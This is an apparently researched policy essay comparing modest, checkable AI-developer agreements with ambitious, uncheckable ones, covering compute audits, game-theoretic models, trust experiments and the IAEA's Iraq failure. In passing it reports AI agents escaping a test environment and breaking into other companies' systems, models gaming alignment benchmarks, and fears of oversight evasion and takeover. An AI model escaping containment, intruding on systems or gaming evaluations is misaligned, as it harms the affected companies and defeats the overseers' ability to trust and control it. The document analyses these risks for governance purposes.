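# Weak but checkable agreements among AI developers versus ambitious unverifiable ones

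## What are the two kinds of agreement, and what is in dispute?

In an agreement among AI developers, competing companies, or the governments with authority over them, accept terms meant to reduce the risks of the AI systems the companies build. These risks include cyberattacks and biological weapons made with an AI system's help, and systems that escape human control. A few companies build the most capable models, called frontier models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI, with Chinese companies some months behind. A company that slows down alone loses ground to the rest, so proposals for restraint usually involve an agreement. Supporters of restraint disagree about what the first agreement should contain.

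AI companies might sign a pact in which each reports every quarter how it divided its computing power, or compute, between building better models, safety research and serving customers, and an outside auditor checks the figures. The auditor could catch a company that falsified its report, but a company could file accurate reports while developing new models as fast as ever. In a second pact, the same companies might each promise to build nothing they cannot keep under control. That promise would change a great deal if they kept it, but outsiders have no reliable way to find out whether they do.

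### What leaves evidence and what does not

Verification is any process that other parties or an independent body use to determine whether a party is keeping its commitments. An agreement is checkable if verification would probably detect a serious breach. Checkability is a matter of degree and depends heavily on what the parties have committed to.

Compute is well suited to verification, mostly for physical reasons. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), frontier models need large data centres full of specialised chips, inspectors can measure what the chips do, and a single manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. The Board's list of things outsiders could verify now or soon includes how much compute a developer has, how it splits that compute between training and running models, where the chips are, and whether the developer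 followed its declared testing procedures. Access and documents are even simpler to verify because the questions have yes-or-no answers, such as whether an evaluator has a working login or whether a company has published its safety policy.

An auditor of compute has to confirm that declared uses are what the developer says they are, and that no undeclared uses exist, for example in a hidden data centre. The second task is much harder. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research institute RAND, draws this distinction and describes six largely independent methods, including security features inside chips, devices that intercept the traffic between chips, and whistleblower programmes. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work. It will probably be possible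 to circumvent the hardware methods until research on them advances a good deal. The UN Scientific Advisory Board found that expert estimates for hardware verification between rival states range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Verification is far easier with an American company that lets auditors in than with a state determined to hide what it is doing.

Compute reports also depend on deciding which work counts as improving a model's capabilities, and people can dispute that decision. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition that deliberately errs towards counting too much, because companies would relabel their projects to escape a narrow one. They accept that the boundaries are too fuzzy for a perfect classification.

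The promise to build nothing uncontrollable depends on different facts: what a model would do if it had the chance to evade oversight, how good a company's safety research is, and what its managers intend. Capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something specified, such as help with a cyberattack, cover only part of this because they don't measure what a model will try to do. Alignment research, the work on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, addresses that question but has no settled way of measuring success. Developers do report scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that training may simply have taught the models to game those benchmarks. Cotra also finds companies' claims about the risk of losing control too imprecise for anyone to confirm or refute. Cotra works at METR,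 a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and would itself do much of the verifying.

Some proposals try to close the gap with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. An auditor can easily confirm that a safety case exists, but it is much harder to tell whether its conclusion is right. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues that nobody currently knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe.

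### Checkable does not mean weak

An agreement's strength, or depth, is how far it makes the parties depart from what they would have done without it. Depth and checkability vary separately, so there are four combinations of weak or strong and checkable or uncheckable.

| | Checkable | Uncheckable |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Publish a safety policy and a summary of each new model's test results | Declare support for slowing down, with no rate and no date |
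| Strong | Halt large training runs, with inspectors tracking the chips | Build nothing you cannot keep under control |

California and New York already require developers to publish safety frameworks and evaluations of their frontier models, according to Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. A company that would have published them anyway gives up nothing by agreeing to publish them.

There are serious proposals for terms that are both strong and checkable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets out a draft treaty. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computation used in any training run and ban research that leads towards superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Inspectors would enforce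 the limit by tracking chips and checking their use. Scher and colleagues believe the plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but that advances in AI would make it less effective. A later MIRI working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), proposes monitoring equipment that rival states could quickly fit to existing data centres.

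A domestic version is simpler. *How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, describes a rule that companies must spend some minimum share of their compute on serving outside customers. A 70% minimum slows research, while a 100% minimum amounts to a pause on building more capable models. Auditors do much the same work in both cases.

Strong, checkable terms can still fail to achieve their purpose. Baker and colleagues warn that proving a model was trained with fewer than a given number of operations doesn't show that the limit reduces the danger. Still, many people who want restraint would choose strong, checkable terms if they were available. They disagree about what to sign while such terms are politically or technically out of reach.

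### Why the question became pressing in 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means deliberately slowing the arrival of more capable AI without necessarily halting development. The signatories, who numbered 1,171 at one count, included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They feared that AI systems would soon automate AI research and that progress would then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. On 21 July OpenAI had disclosed that its own agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into the systems of at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* explains that everyone may be safer if all developers slow down together, but any developer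 that slows down alone risks falling behind. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing, but they did not specify a limit, what would trigger one, or how to check compliance.

The heads of the companies went slightly further in September. On 12 September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the essay within nine hours, but that the executives had yet to agree on what "slow" meant. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that a refusal would show that the calls for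 a slowdown were a bid for regulatory capture.

One concrete commitment followed, which was to admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. Anthropic agreed to this and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were also discussing an industry standards body that would test models before release, though those talks began before the September endorsements, as Rubio-Licht (2026) noted in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*. In October Altman was still presenting three different pacing proposals to OpenAI's staff, according to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*. By November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, was outlining legislation with audits and speed limits while rejecting a pause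 outright.

Plans described as "pacing" differ a great deal. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, makes any slowdown conditional. Policymakers would first set danger thresholds, and resources would move away from risky research only when a company crossed one. Westover wants restrictions immediately, arguing that the Hugging Face break-in and security failures at AI companies already show that developing AI at full speed is unsafe.

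How easy a deal is to reach is also a poor guide to how easy it is to check. According to ABC News, Amodei ranked a ban on narrow, obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, as the easiest international deal politically. He ranked shared testing before release as harder, and a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves as harder still. But someone could break the ban on weapons work with a few chips, and most of the verification methods that Baker and colleagues survey are designed for thousands of chips running for months. The speed limit would at least apply to activity on that scale.

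### The case on each side

People who favor starting with modest, checkable terms argue that each company keeps racing because it expects its rivals to cheat on any promise they can break unseen. Audited reports would give every company reliable information about what the others are doing, even if the agreement restricted nothing, and the same logs, auditors and access rights could later be used to check compliance with stricter rules. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every slowdown short of switching off the chips needs audited compute accounts, because the obvious way to cheat is to do forbidden work on machines that nobody is watching. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, add that later regulation would be faster to write if companies had already tested an auditing process. Amodei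 defends embedded evaluators on similar grounds. None of them thinks the first step is enough. Larsen and Dean estimate that even a 15% cap on compute for capabilities research would delay runaway AI progress by about a year, which they say is most likely not enough to prevent an AI takeover. Amodei wrote in June 2026 that transparency laws and similar measures "are not enough, but they have felt like all that was possible".

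Others fear that a modest agreement can leave the world worse off than no agreement. They worry that a company that passes its audits will look safe, legislators will turn to other issues, and researchers will focus on what auditors measure, while the main danger lies in what the audits omit. Westover expects companies under a safety-case regime to "continue dangerously but now with a stamp of approval", and wants immediate curbs on AI research followed by an attempt at an international ban. Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, reports that AI systems are evolving faster than the methods for evaluating them. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and observes that the company proposing the terms is currently winning the race. Cotra argues that companies and outside investigators should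 produce far more evidence about risk before anyone discusses verifying claims.

Few of these critics defend promises that nobody can check. Westover's preferred stopgaps include limits on compute. The worry about a stamp of approval applies much more to safety cases, which depend on an assessor's judgement, than to compute reports. The closest thing to an uncheckable promise in the current debate is a commitment to stop later, once models become dangerous. Westover finds such a commitment hard to believe and would prefer that companies accept the disadvantages of slowing now.

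### Six claims to test

Much of the disagreement comes down to factual claims, and history or experiment can bear on each of them.

1. Companies keep modest terms. The useful comparison is between commitments under audit and commitments without one. If companies break both equally often, the argument for checkable terms fails at the start.
2. Modest terms grow. Their supporters hope for a ratchet, a process in which each agreement makes a stronger next one easier and a retreat harder. The AI Futures Project expects early pacing to set a precedent and build practical skill. Arms control and environmental treaties supply decades of cases in which to look for the same pattern.
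3. Passing the checks misleads people. False assurance is more confidence in a developer's safety than the checks it passed can justify. The evidence to look for is how often audits and tests missed failures that came later.
4. Weak measures displace strong ones. In crowding out, a weaker measure reduces the support for a stronger one, or its chances. The AI Futures Project worries that badly run risk assessments could do this to rules that are harder to game.
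5. Checkable terms redirect research. An auditor can count the compute a company spends on safety far more easily than the value of what its researchers find, so companies may favour work that is easy to count over work on alignment.
6. There is time. A ratchet needs years between one agreement and the next. Amodei feared in September that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could take over the entire internet, while the UN Scientific Advisory Board expected sophisticated verification inside chips to take a few years to develop and install.

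## Why might modest terms that can be checked do more than stronger promises?

Rival AI companies have no common authority to punish one that breaks a pact, and neither do the governments of the United States and China. A pact therefore lasts only while each party expects to lose more than it gains by cheating. Economists study this problem with repeated games, in which the same players meet many times and can react to each other's past actions. The reasoning favours modest terms that outsiders can check, but it depends on conditions that AI companies may not meet.

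### The enforcement argument

Suppose two developers make a pact that runs from quarter to quarter. Its depth, d, ranges from 0, where neither changes its behaviour, to 1, where both do everything they can to reduce the danger. Each quarter in which both comply is worth bd to each developer, where b is the benefit per unit of depth.

A developer that cheats for one quarter gains an extra kd², where d is the depth of the restraint both sides agreed to and k sets the size of the temptation. The gain grows with the square of the depth because cheating is more valuable when the other side holds back more. A secret training run gives a much larger advantage over a rival that has stopped training than over one that is training almost as much in the open. The other developer has a probability p of detecting the cheating, and if it does, it ends the pact for good. The discount factor, δ, measures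 how much a developer cares about the next quarter compared with this one.

If the pact survives, it will be worth δbd next quarter, δ²bd the quarter after that, and so on, which adds up to δbd/(1 − δ). A cheat loses that sum with probability p. Complying is therefore at least as good as cheating when

kd² ≤ pδbd / (1 − δ).

Dividing both sides by kd gives the greatest depth the pact can sustain:

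d ≤ pδb / (k(1 − δ)).

Doubling the chance of detection doubles the depth that self-interest will support. With b = 1, k = 9 and δ = 0.9 (round figures for illustration, not estimates), everything on the right cancels except p, and the limit is d ≤ p.

| Pact | Depth (d) | Chance of detection (p) | Gain from cheating | Expected loss from cheating | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest, audited | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.81 | 2.16 | Holds |
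| Ambitious, hard to verify | 0.8 | 0.1 | 5.76 | 0.72 | Fails |
| Ambitious, audited | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5.76 | 5.76 | Just holds |

The modest pact gives each developer 0.3 a quarter. The ambitious pact would give each more than twice that if both complied, but nobody can verify compliance, and they get nothing once both cheat. The ambitious terms would barely hold if auditors could catch cheating four times out of five.

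The result also depends on how long a company expects the pact to matter. A discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to about ten quarters, or two and a half years. The modest pact holds down to a factor of about 0.77, or a little over a year. A company that expects the race to end sooner has no selfish reason to keep even the modest terms. Amodei's September warning of a takeover within a year implies a horizon too short to sustain the modest pact.

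### When the ambitious promise does better

So far we have assumed that both developers are purely selfish. But some people keep promises they could safely break, and some companies might too. Let q be the probability that the other developer keeps the ambitious promise out of conviction. The promise is then worth 0.8q on average, compared with a guaranteed 0.3 from the modest pact, so the ambitious promise is the better choice whenever q is above 0.375.

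In the experiments in *Lavish Returns on Cheap Talk* (2007), players became more trusting and more trustworthy when they could talk, even though nothing they said was binding. The effect was strongest when they reached an agreement in words instead of only exchanging numerical proposals. It is much less certain that talking would restrain a company with a great deal of money at stake.

The required q also rises quickly under less generous assumptions. The 0.375 figure assumes that a developer loses nothing when it keeps its word and its partner cheats. If it loses 0.2 because it has fallen behind, q has to exceed 0.5. Adding partners makes the requirement stricter too. In a pact among the five best-known frontier companies, each would have four partners. If one cheat is enough to ruin the pact and the companies decide independently, each partner has to be about 78% likely to keep its word,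 even without the 0.2 loss.

The modest pact can also fail because its limits are too weak. Suppose that no depth below 0.5 reduces the danger at all, perhaps because a slightly slower race leads to the same outcome. A pact of depth 0.3 would then be useless, and companies that understood this would have no reason to keep it. Larsen and Dean doubt that a 15% cap on capabilities research would prevent a takeover, which suggests that the worry is realistic.

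Good verification could get the parties out of this trap. If auditors caught 80% of cheats, they could support any depth up to 0.8, so the parties could deepen the terms until they passed the threshold, whereas auditors who caught only 40% could not support any pact deep enough to help. If there is a threshold, a modest first pact is worth signing mainly for the auditing system it creates, and only if the parties later use that system to check a stronger pact.

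### High compliance can mean that a treaty requires little

Supporters of modest terms hope that a good record of compliance will justify stronger ones. Political scientists had much the same argument about treaties in the 1990s. Scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes had found that states keep most of their international agreements even though hardly anyone enforces them. They attributed most breaches to vague wording, governments that lacked the capacity to comply, and social or economic changes that nobody could control. They recommended consultation, technical help and openness, and thought punishment was mostly useless.

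Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states usually comply with treaties but dispute that this shows enforcement is unnecessary. States choose which treaties to sign, and they seldom spend years negotiating one that they expect everybody to break. Downs and colleagues compare the inference to that of a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts, finds no more of them in schools that have cut rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. Similarly, a high rate of compliance may show only that the treaty required little beyond what states were going to do anyway.

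In one trade model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100% without a treaty. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to protect a 5% cut, but even the threat of retaliating forever, with a discount factor of 0.95, cannot protect a cut of more than 37.19%. The countries respond to any violation, however slight, so this limit remains even when detection is not a problem.

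The paper's historical evidence supports the same conclusion. Many well-kept treaties required little change. The SALT II nuclear treaty left room for 50–70% more weapons, and most of the cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. Where rules did become much stricter, enforcement usually became stronger too. Under the old world trade agreement, GATT, either party to a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. When governments agreed to stricter trade rules in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, where a ruling takes effect unless every member rejects it.

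The case closest to the choice facing AI developers is oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit or more. In 1978 they began to require separate tanks for ballast water instead, which replaced a promise about conduct on the open sea with one about equipment. Almost all owners complied, even though they lost cargo space and had to pay for the equipment, so the high compliance was not the result of an easy rule. Ports could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

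Detection achieves little if nobody acts on it. After the First World War, the naval powers agreed in Washington to limit their warships, but Japan repeatedly broke the rules. According to Downs and colleagues, the United States missed most of these violations, and domestic politics kept it from responding to the ones it knew about or suspected. An AI pact could have the same weakness. The obvious way for companies to punish a cheat is to start racing again, but that endangers them too. They may therefore overlook a breach, and a rival that expects this can ignore the auditors. A fine, or a government's power to stop a training run, would be a more believable threat.

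Downs and colleagues picked several of their cases as counterexamples, so the cases cannot show how often treaties need enforcement. They also concede that changes in technology, prices, domestic politics and ideas have done more for international cooperation than all enforcement and dispute resolution combined, but they object that policymakers know little about how to bring such changes about. In the AI model, a change of ideas would raise b. If companies came to believe that restraint was worth twice as much to them, the same auditors could support a pact twice as deep. Better evidence of danger might therefore do as much for a pact as better inspection, which supports Cotra's demand that companies publish far more about risk.

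The same correction applies to AI companies that keep a promise to publish what they were publishing already.

### How a small step might build trust

A modest pact could be worth more than its immediate benefit if it helped companies learn whom they can trust. In the early 1960s the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a way for the United States and the Soviet Union to build trust, called graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction, or GRIT. One side would announce a small concession, carry it out on schedule whatever the other side did, and invite a response. The concession had to be easy to verify and could not leave the country defenceless. If the other side responded in kind, the next concession could be larger. David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to make a unilateral gesture of this kind, though Osgood's plan would have started with something smaller.

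Economists later worked out when starting small should succeed. Joel Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* models two partners who jointly choose the stakes of their relationship, without knowing whether the other is the type to betray it. In the best equilibria, they generally start small and raise the stakes over time. Good and bad partners reveal themselves quickly, and two good partners can end up cooperating however pessimistic they were at first. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, found that the only arrangement that passes a demanding test of whether the partners would later want to renegotiate it is one that starts small.

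A small step can also test competence. *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (Rauch and Watson, 1999) models firms that place a trial order with a supplier in a developing country to find out whether it can handle a large one. Similarly, a trial audit of compute could show whether the auditors can do the job, even if it revealed nothing about a company's intentions.

Learning about intentions is harder, because a company that plans to cheat later has reason to behave well now. *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* (Kydd, 2000) shows that a gesture is reassuring only if trustworthy parties are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take the risk it involves. Otherwise, the gesture doesn't help others tell them apart.

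*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes, 2020) presents a later version of Kydd's model in which two players meet twice. Each knows whether it is benign or hostile but doesn't know which the other is. A benign player likes mutual cooperation best, while a hostile player would rather exploit a partner who cooperates.

| What happens | Payoff to a benign player | Payoff to a hostile player |
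|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 1 |
| The player defects and its partner cooperates | 1 | 2 |
| Both defect | 0 | 0 |
| The player cooperates and its partner defects | −1 | −1 |

In the first meeting, all these payoffs are multiplied by a number s, which sets the size of the first step relative to what comes later. Suppose each player thinks there is a one-in-three chance that its partner is benign, and that benign players cooperate at the first meeting while hostile ones don't. A hostile player who defects at once can expect 2s/3 and gets nothing later, because its partner now knows it is hostile. If it pretends to be benign, it can expect (2 − s)/3, including the chance to exploit a trusting partner at the second meeting. Pretending is therefore better when s is below two-thirds. A benign player can expect 2/3 from cooperating and s/3 from holding back, so it cooperates when s is below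 2. Cooperation at the first meeting therefore separates the two types only when s is between two-thirds and 2.

When the players trust each other less, the first step has to be smaller and there is less room for error. If the chance of a benign partner is one in ten, the same calculation puts s between 0.2 and 0.25. Kydd concluded that a suitable first step always exists, however deep the distrust. That holds in the model, but real negotiators would have to choose a step within a very narrow range without knowing exactly how little the other side trusts them.

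Yoder and Haynes had 321 people, nearly all Purdue undergraduates, play this game for small sums of money. When the first meeting was worth a fifth as much as the second, benign players made less than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperation was weak evidence of good intentions. When it was worth twice as much, they made nearly 85%, but far fewer of them dared to cooperate. Pairs of benign players did best when the first meeting's stakes were between these two levels, as Kydd's theory implies. Even so, their rate of cooperation at the second meeting never exceeded 54%, and reached that level only when the experimenters had told them that two players in three were benign. When only one in three was benign, benign pairs failed to cooperate 60–80% of the time even at middling stakes. Many players were more suspicious than the odds justified and lost money as a result.

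The AI commitments that are easiest to make are weak evidence of a company's intentions. A careless company can publish a safety policy as easily as a careful one, and where the law already requires publication, publishing one reveals nothing about intentions. Admitting embedded evaluators is more informative, provided the company can't choose what they see, because a company with something to hide has more to fear from them. A real cut in the compute used for capabilities research is more informative still, because a company that planned to use the pause to get ahead would give up much more than one that wanted to slow down anyway.

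The enforcement argument therefore conflicts with the trust argument. A pact that auditors can easily enforce will hold even among companies that would cheat if they could, so their compliance is poor evidence that anyone could rely on them under a pact that was harder to check.

### Raising the stakes slowly

Small steps may give willing partners the confidence to go further, even if they don't expose bad ones. An experiment at Renmin University of China in July 2010 tested this with 256 people in groups of four. In every round, each person received 20 points and could either pay a fixed stake into a common project or pay nothing. If all four paid, each got back twice the stake. If anyone paid nothing, those who had paid lost their stake. Players could not communicate, and after a failure they learned only that somebody had not paid.

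Some groups faced a high stake, usually 14 points, in all twelve rounds. Others played six rounds at 2 points and then jumped to the high stake. In the remaining groups, the stake rose by 2 points a round until it reached the same level. In the last round, when every group faced the high stake, 61.1% of the groups whose stakes had risen gradually were still cooperating, compared with 33.3% of those that had jumped and 16.7% of those that had started high. There were only 18 groups of each kind, and the advantage of a gradual rise over a jump fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance.

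The groups that jumped had done about as well as the climbers until then, with roughly 70% succeeding at low stakes. But more than half of the groups that succeeded in the sixth round failed in the seventh. An easy first agreement did not, by itself, prepare them for a much harder one. Fewer than a fifth of the groups that failed once succeeded in the following round, so a badly designed first pact could be worse than a delay.

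The confidence that players gained did not last in new groups either. When the experimenters mixed everyone into new groups, 86.1% of the people who had climbed slowly contributed in the first round, against 73.9% of the rest. The gap vanished as soon as the slow climbers found that their new partners were less reliable. Trust among a few American companies might be just as fragile if a new competitor, or a Chinese one, joined the pact.

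The game differs from an AI race in two ways that probably make gradual agreements look more effective than they would be. First, a player who held back gained nothing from the others' contributions, so nobody had a reason to exploit a trusting partner. In an experiment that James Andreoni and Larry Samuelson published in 2006, players did have that temptation. Starting small was again the best plan, but players still cooperated little in the round with the higher stakes. Second, the experimenters in Beijing raised the stakes themselves. AI companies would have to agree to each increase, and a company content with the current terms could refuse. Writing the later steps into the first agreement would remove some of that difficulty but would make the first agreement harder to reach.

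### Whether checks weaken trust

Enforcement can get in the way of trust, because good behaviour no longer shows what a partner is like if a contract requires it. Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan tested this idea in an experiment published in 2002 and described in Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers*. One player received $8 and could keep it or hand it to a second player, which tripled it to $24. The second player could then split the money evenly, or keep $20 and return $4. They played four rounds. Some of the first players heard that their partner had chosen a binding contract, and then, after two rounds, that the partner had turned it down.

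Every first player handed over the money while a contract was in force, but only about 40% did once it was gone. Among players who never had a contract, about 86% trusted their partner at the start, and there was no similar drop in the third round. Two rounds of good behaviour under contract had apparently built very little trust. But the drop is hard to interpret, because suddenly refusing a contract is itself enough to make a partner look suspicious. Under either reading, if an AI company withdraws from voluntary audits after a few years, its rivals may trust it less than if the audits had never existed.

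*Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?* cites several other studies in which devices meant to enforce cooperation made people less willing to cooperate. But Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025), in *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, found that trust and enforcement can also reinforce each other. In their experiment, employers offered wages and asked for a level of effort, and workers who accepted could then choose how hard to work. The researchers varied whether wage promises were binding and whether employers could see a worker's past effort. They also raised or lowered employers' trust beforehand by showing them real examples of workers who had behaved well or badly in earlier sessions.

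When wage promises were not binding, employers rarely kept them, workers soon stopped believing them, and extra trust at the start made no difference. When promises were binding and employers could see workers' past effort, trusting employers offered good wages to workers with good records, and both sides gained. Distrustful employers never made the generous offers that would have shown them which workers deserved better, so the improved enforcement did little for them. A new auditing system might likewise achieve little among AI companies already convinced that their rivals will cheat.

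Agreeing to inspection can itself be a sign of trust, because a country that lets inspectors in accepts that it is vulnerable to the other side. *Trust or verification?* (Wheeler, Baker and Considine, 2016) makes this argument about the 1987 nuclear treaty between Mikhail Gorbachev and the United States. A company that opens its compute accounts to rivals or their auditors takes a comparable risk with its commercial secrets.

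The difference in what players were free to do helps reconcile the two experiments. Malhotra and Murnighan's contract left the partner no choice, so there was nothing to learn from what the partner did. In Bartling and colleagues' experiment, workers could always slack off, and employers could see who didn't. Lifland's proposed audited compute disclosures are closer to the second arrangement because they would impose no limit. A company that used less compute than it could to make its models more capable would be showing restraint that no rule required, and an auditor would confirm this to its rivals. A cap would restrain companies more, but their compliance would be weaker evidence of what they would do without one.

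## Can passing the checks make a developer look safer than it is?

Even an honest and competent auditor can leave people more confident in a developer than they should be. The checks may cover only part of the danger, as when auditors confirm a company's compute accounts but don't examine whether its models would evade oversight. An unsafe developer may pass because the checks are easy or because it knows how to prepare for them. Lawmakers, customers or journalists may also read a narrow pass as a general one, taking "no serious help with biological weapons" to mean "safe".

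### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives, gives the value of a pass. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that a developer is as likely to be safe as unsafe. Safe developers pass a certain check 95% of the time, and unsafe ones pass it 60% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the developer is safe is

(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.60) ≈ 0.61.

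The check has raised confidence by only 11 points. A pass is strong evidence of safety only if unsafe developers usually fail. If they passed 10% of the time, the same calculation would give about 90%. Raising the pass rate of safe developers makes little difference, since the result would be only 62.5% even if all of them passed the easy check.

An easy check can be worth running because failing it is more informative than passing it. Only 5% of safe developers fail the easy check, compared with 40% of unsafe ones, so a failure lowers the chance that the developer is safe from 50% to about 11%.

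Developers can also weaken a strict check by controlling how they take it. An unsafe developer with a 10% chance of passing has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five independent attempts, and could publish only the passing result. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that AI developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that draw on confidential information.

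| What the developer has done | Safe developers that would manage it | Unsafe developers that would manage it | Chance that it is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed an easy check | 95% | 60% | 61% |
| Passed a strict check | 95% | 10% | 90% |
| Passed a strict check at least once in five attempts | almost 100% | 41% | 71% |
| Made a promise nobody can check | 95% | 90% | 51% |

Several easy checks together can be as strict as one hard check. Passing five of them would raise confidence that a developer is safe to about 91%, if an unsafe developer's chance of passing each check didn't depend on its results on the others. In practice, a developer that has learned to game one test can probably game others like it, so passing all five would raise confidence by less.

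Stricter testing does nothing about dangers that the tests leave out. Suppose a developer has a 70% chance of being free of each of two unrelated dangers, theft of its models and loss of control over them. The chance that it is free of both is 49%. Even a perfect security audit, repeated many times, could raise that figure only to 70%, because it would not test for loss of control.

Readers can also get false assurance by mistaking the easy check for the strict one. They will then be about 90% confident when the evidence justifies 61%.

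### Iraq before 1991

Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required it to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency had the right and the duty to apply its checks, known as safeguards, to all the nuclear material in the country. The detailed rules, based on a model agreement published in 1972, were much narrower. *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues, 2010), a history from two American national laboratories, explains that inspectors normally went only to facilities that the government had declared, and only to agreed points inside them. They checked that everything in a declaration was accounted for, but paid almost no attention to whether the declaration was complete. Auditors of AI compute would also need to check both things, and would have the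 same reason to neglect completeness, which is harder to check.

Iraq had declared two research reactors and a fuel laboratory at the Tuwaitha research centre. In other buildings on the site, some next door to those under inspection, Iraqi scientists separated plutonium and enriched uranium. The programme also had larger plants elsewhere in Iraq. Iraq properly declared the uranium it had imported from Niger and Portugal, but it also produced more than 100 tons of uranium concentrate at home that was too impure for the reporting rules to cover. It also had no firm duty to disclose several large plants still under construction, because the rules required notice only 180 days before nuclear material arrived.

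Iraq therefore kept passing inspections. In December 1990, four months after it had invaded Kuwait, a British member of parliament asked whether the government would seek a report on the reliability of the latest one. According to Hansard (1990), the official record of Parliament, the minister Douglas Hogg's full reply was "No; we have confidence in the IAEA's safeguards inspection procedures." After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors far wider powers, and they found an extensive weapons programme. In November 1991, Hogg told Parliament that the earlier inspections had shown no significant diversion of safeguarded material, but that Iraq had got round the safeguards (Hansard, 1991).

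Iraq's secret nuclear programme is a strong example of false assurance. In *Timeline Iraq*, an article in the IAEA's own bulletin, Baute (2004) concedes that the international community thought the old safeguards adequate while their loopholes hid the programme for a decade. The specialists were complacent too. Rosenthal and colleagues suggest that the agency may have assumed that national intelligence services would detect any secret programme and report it. In the year before the war, some governments were intercepting equipment bound for Iraq's secret centrifuge project but did not give the agency evidence it could act on. Some governments may therefore have been less confident in private than Hogg was in public.

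Supporters of modest terms can point out that the agency then strengthened its checks. It already had inspectors, a legal foundation and a board where governments could negotiate. In 1992 it began to require design information earlier, and in 1995 its board accepted the use of environmental samples, which can reveal traces of secret nuclear work. In 1997 the board approved the Model Additional Protocol. States that adopt it give inspectors access to every building on a nuclear site, easier access to other places that raise questions, and much more information about their nuclear industries. Baute objects to critics who still use the failures of the 1980s as proof that the agency cannot give credible assurance.

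But the gap, which routine inspections had missed, came to light only after Iraq lost a war and the winners sent in inspectors with powers that no ordinary member state had accepted. Reform then took six years, and governments dropped parts of it during negotiations. The final protocol requires states to report exports of specialised nuclear equipment but does not provide for systematic verification of them, and its lists leave out equipment that also has non-nuclear uses. States can also refuse to apply it. In a joint statement in June 2026, the UK government (2026) and its partners accused Iran of ignoring demands to implement its protocol immediately.

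The case supports both sides, because narrow checks misled people for years but the same institution later became much better at finding what it had missed. But it improved only after the failure. AI developers who start with narrow checks would need to find the gaps before an accident exposes them, and by some of their own forecasts they have much less than six years.

### What tests of AI models can establish

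When a model fails a dangerous task during a test, it may lack the ability, or the testers may have used it badly. For this reason, *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) concludes that evaluations can show that a capability is present but cannot prove that it is absent.

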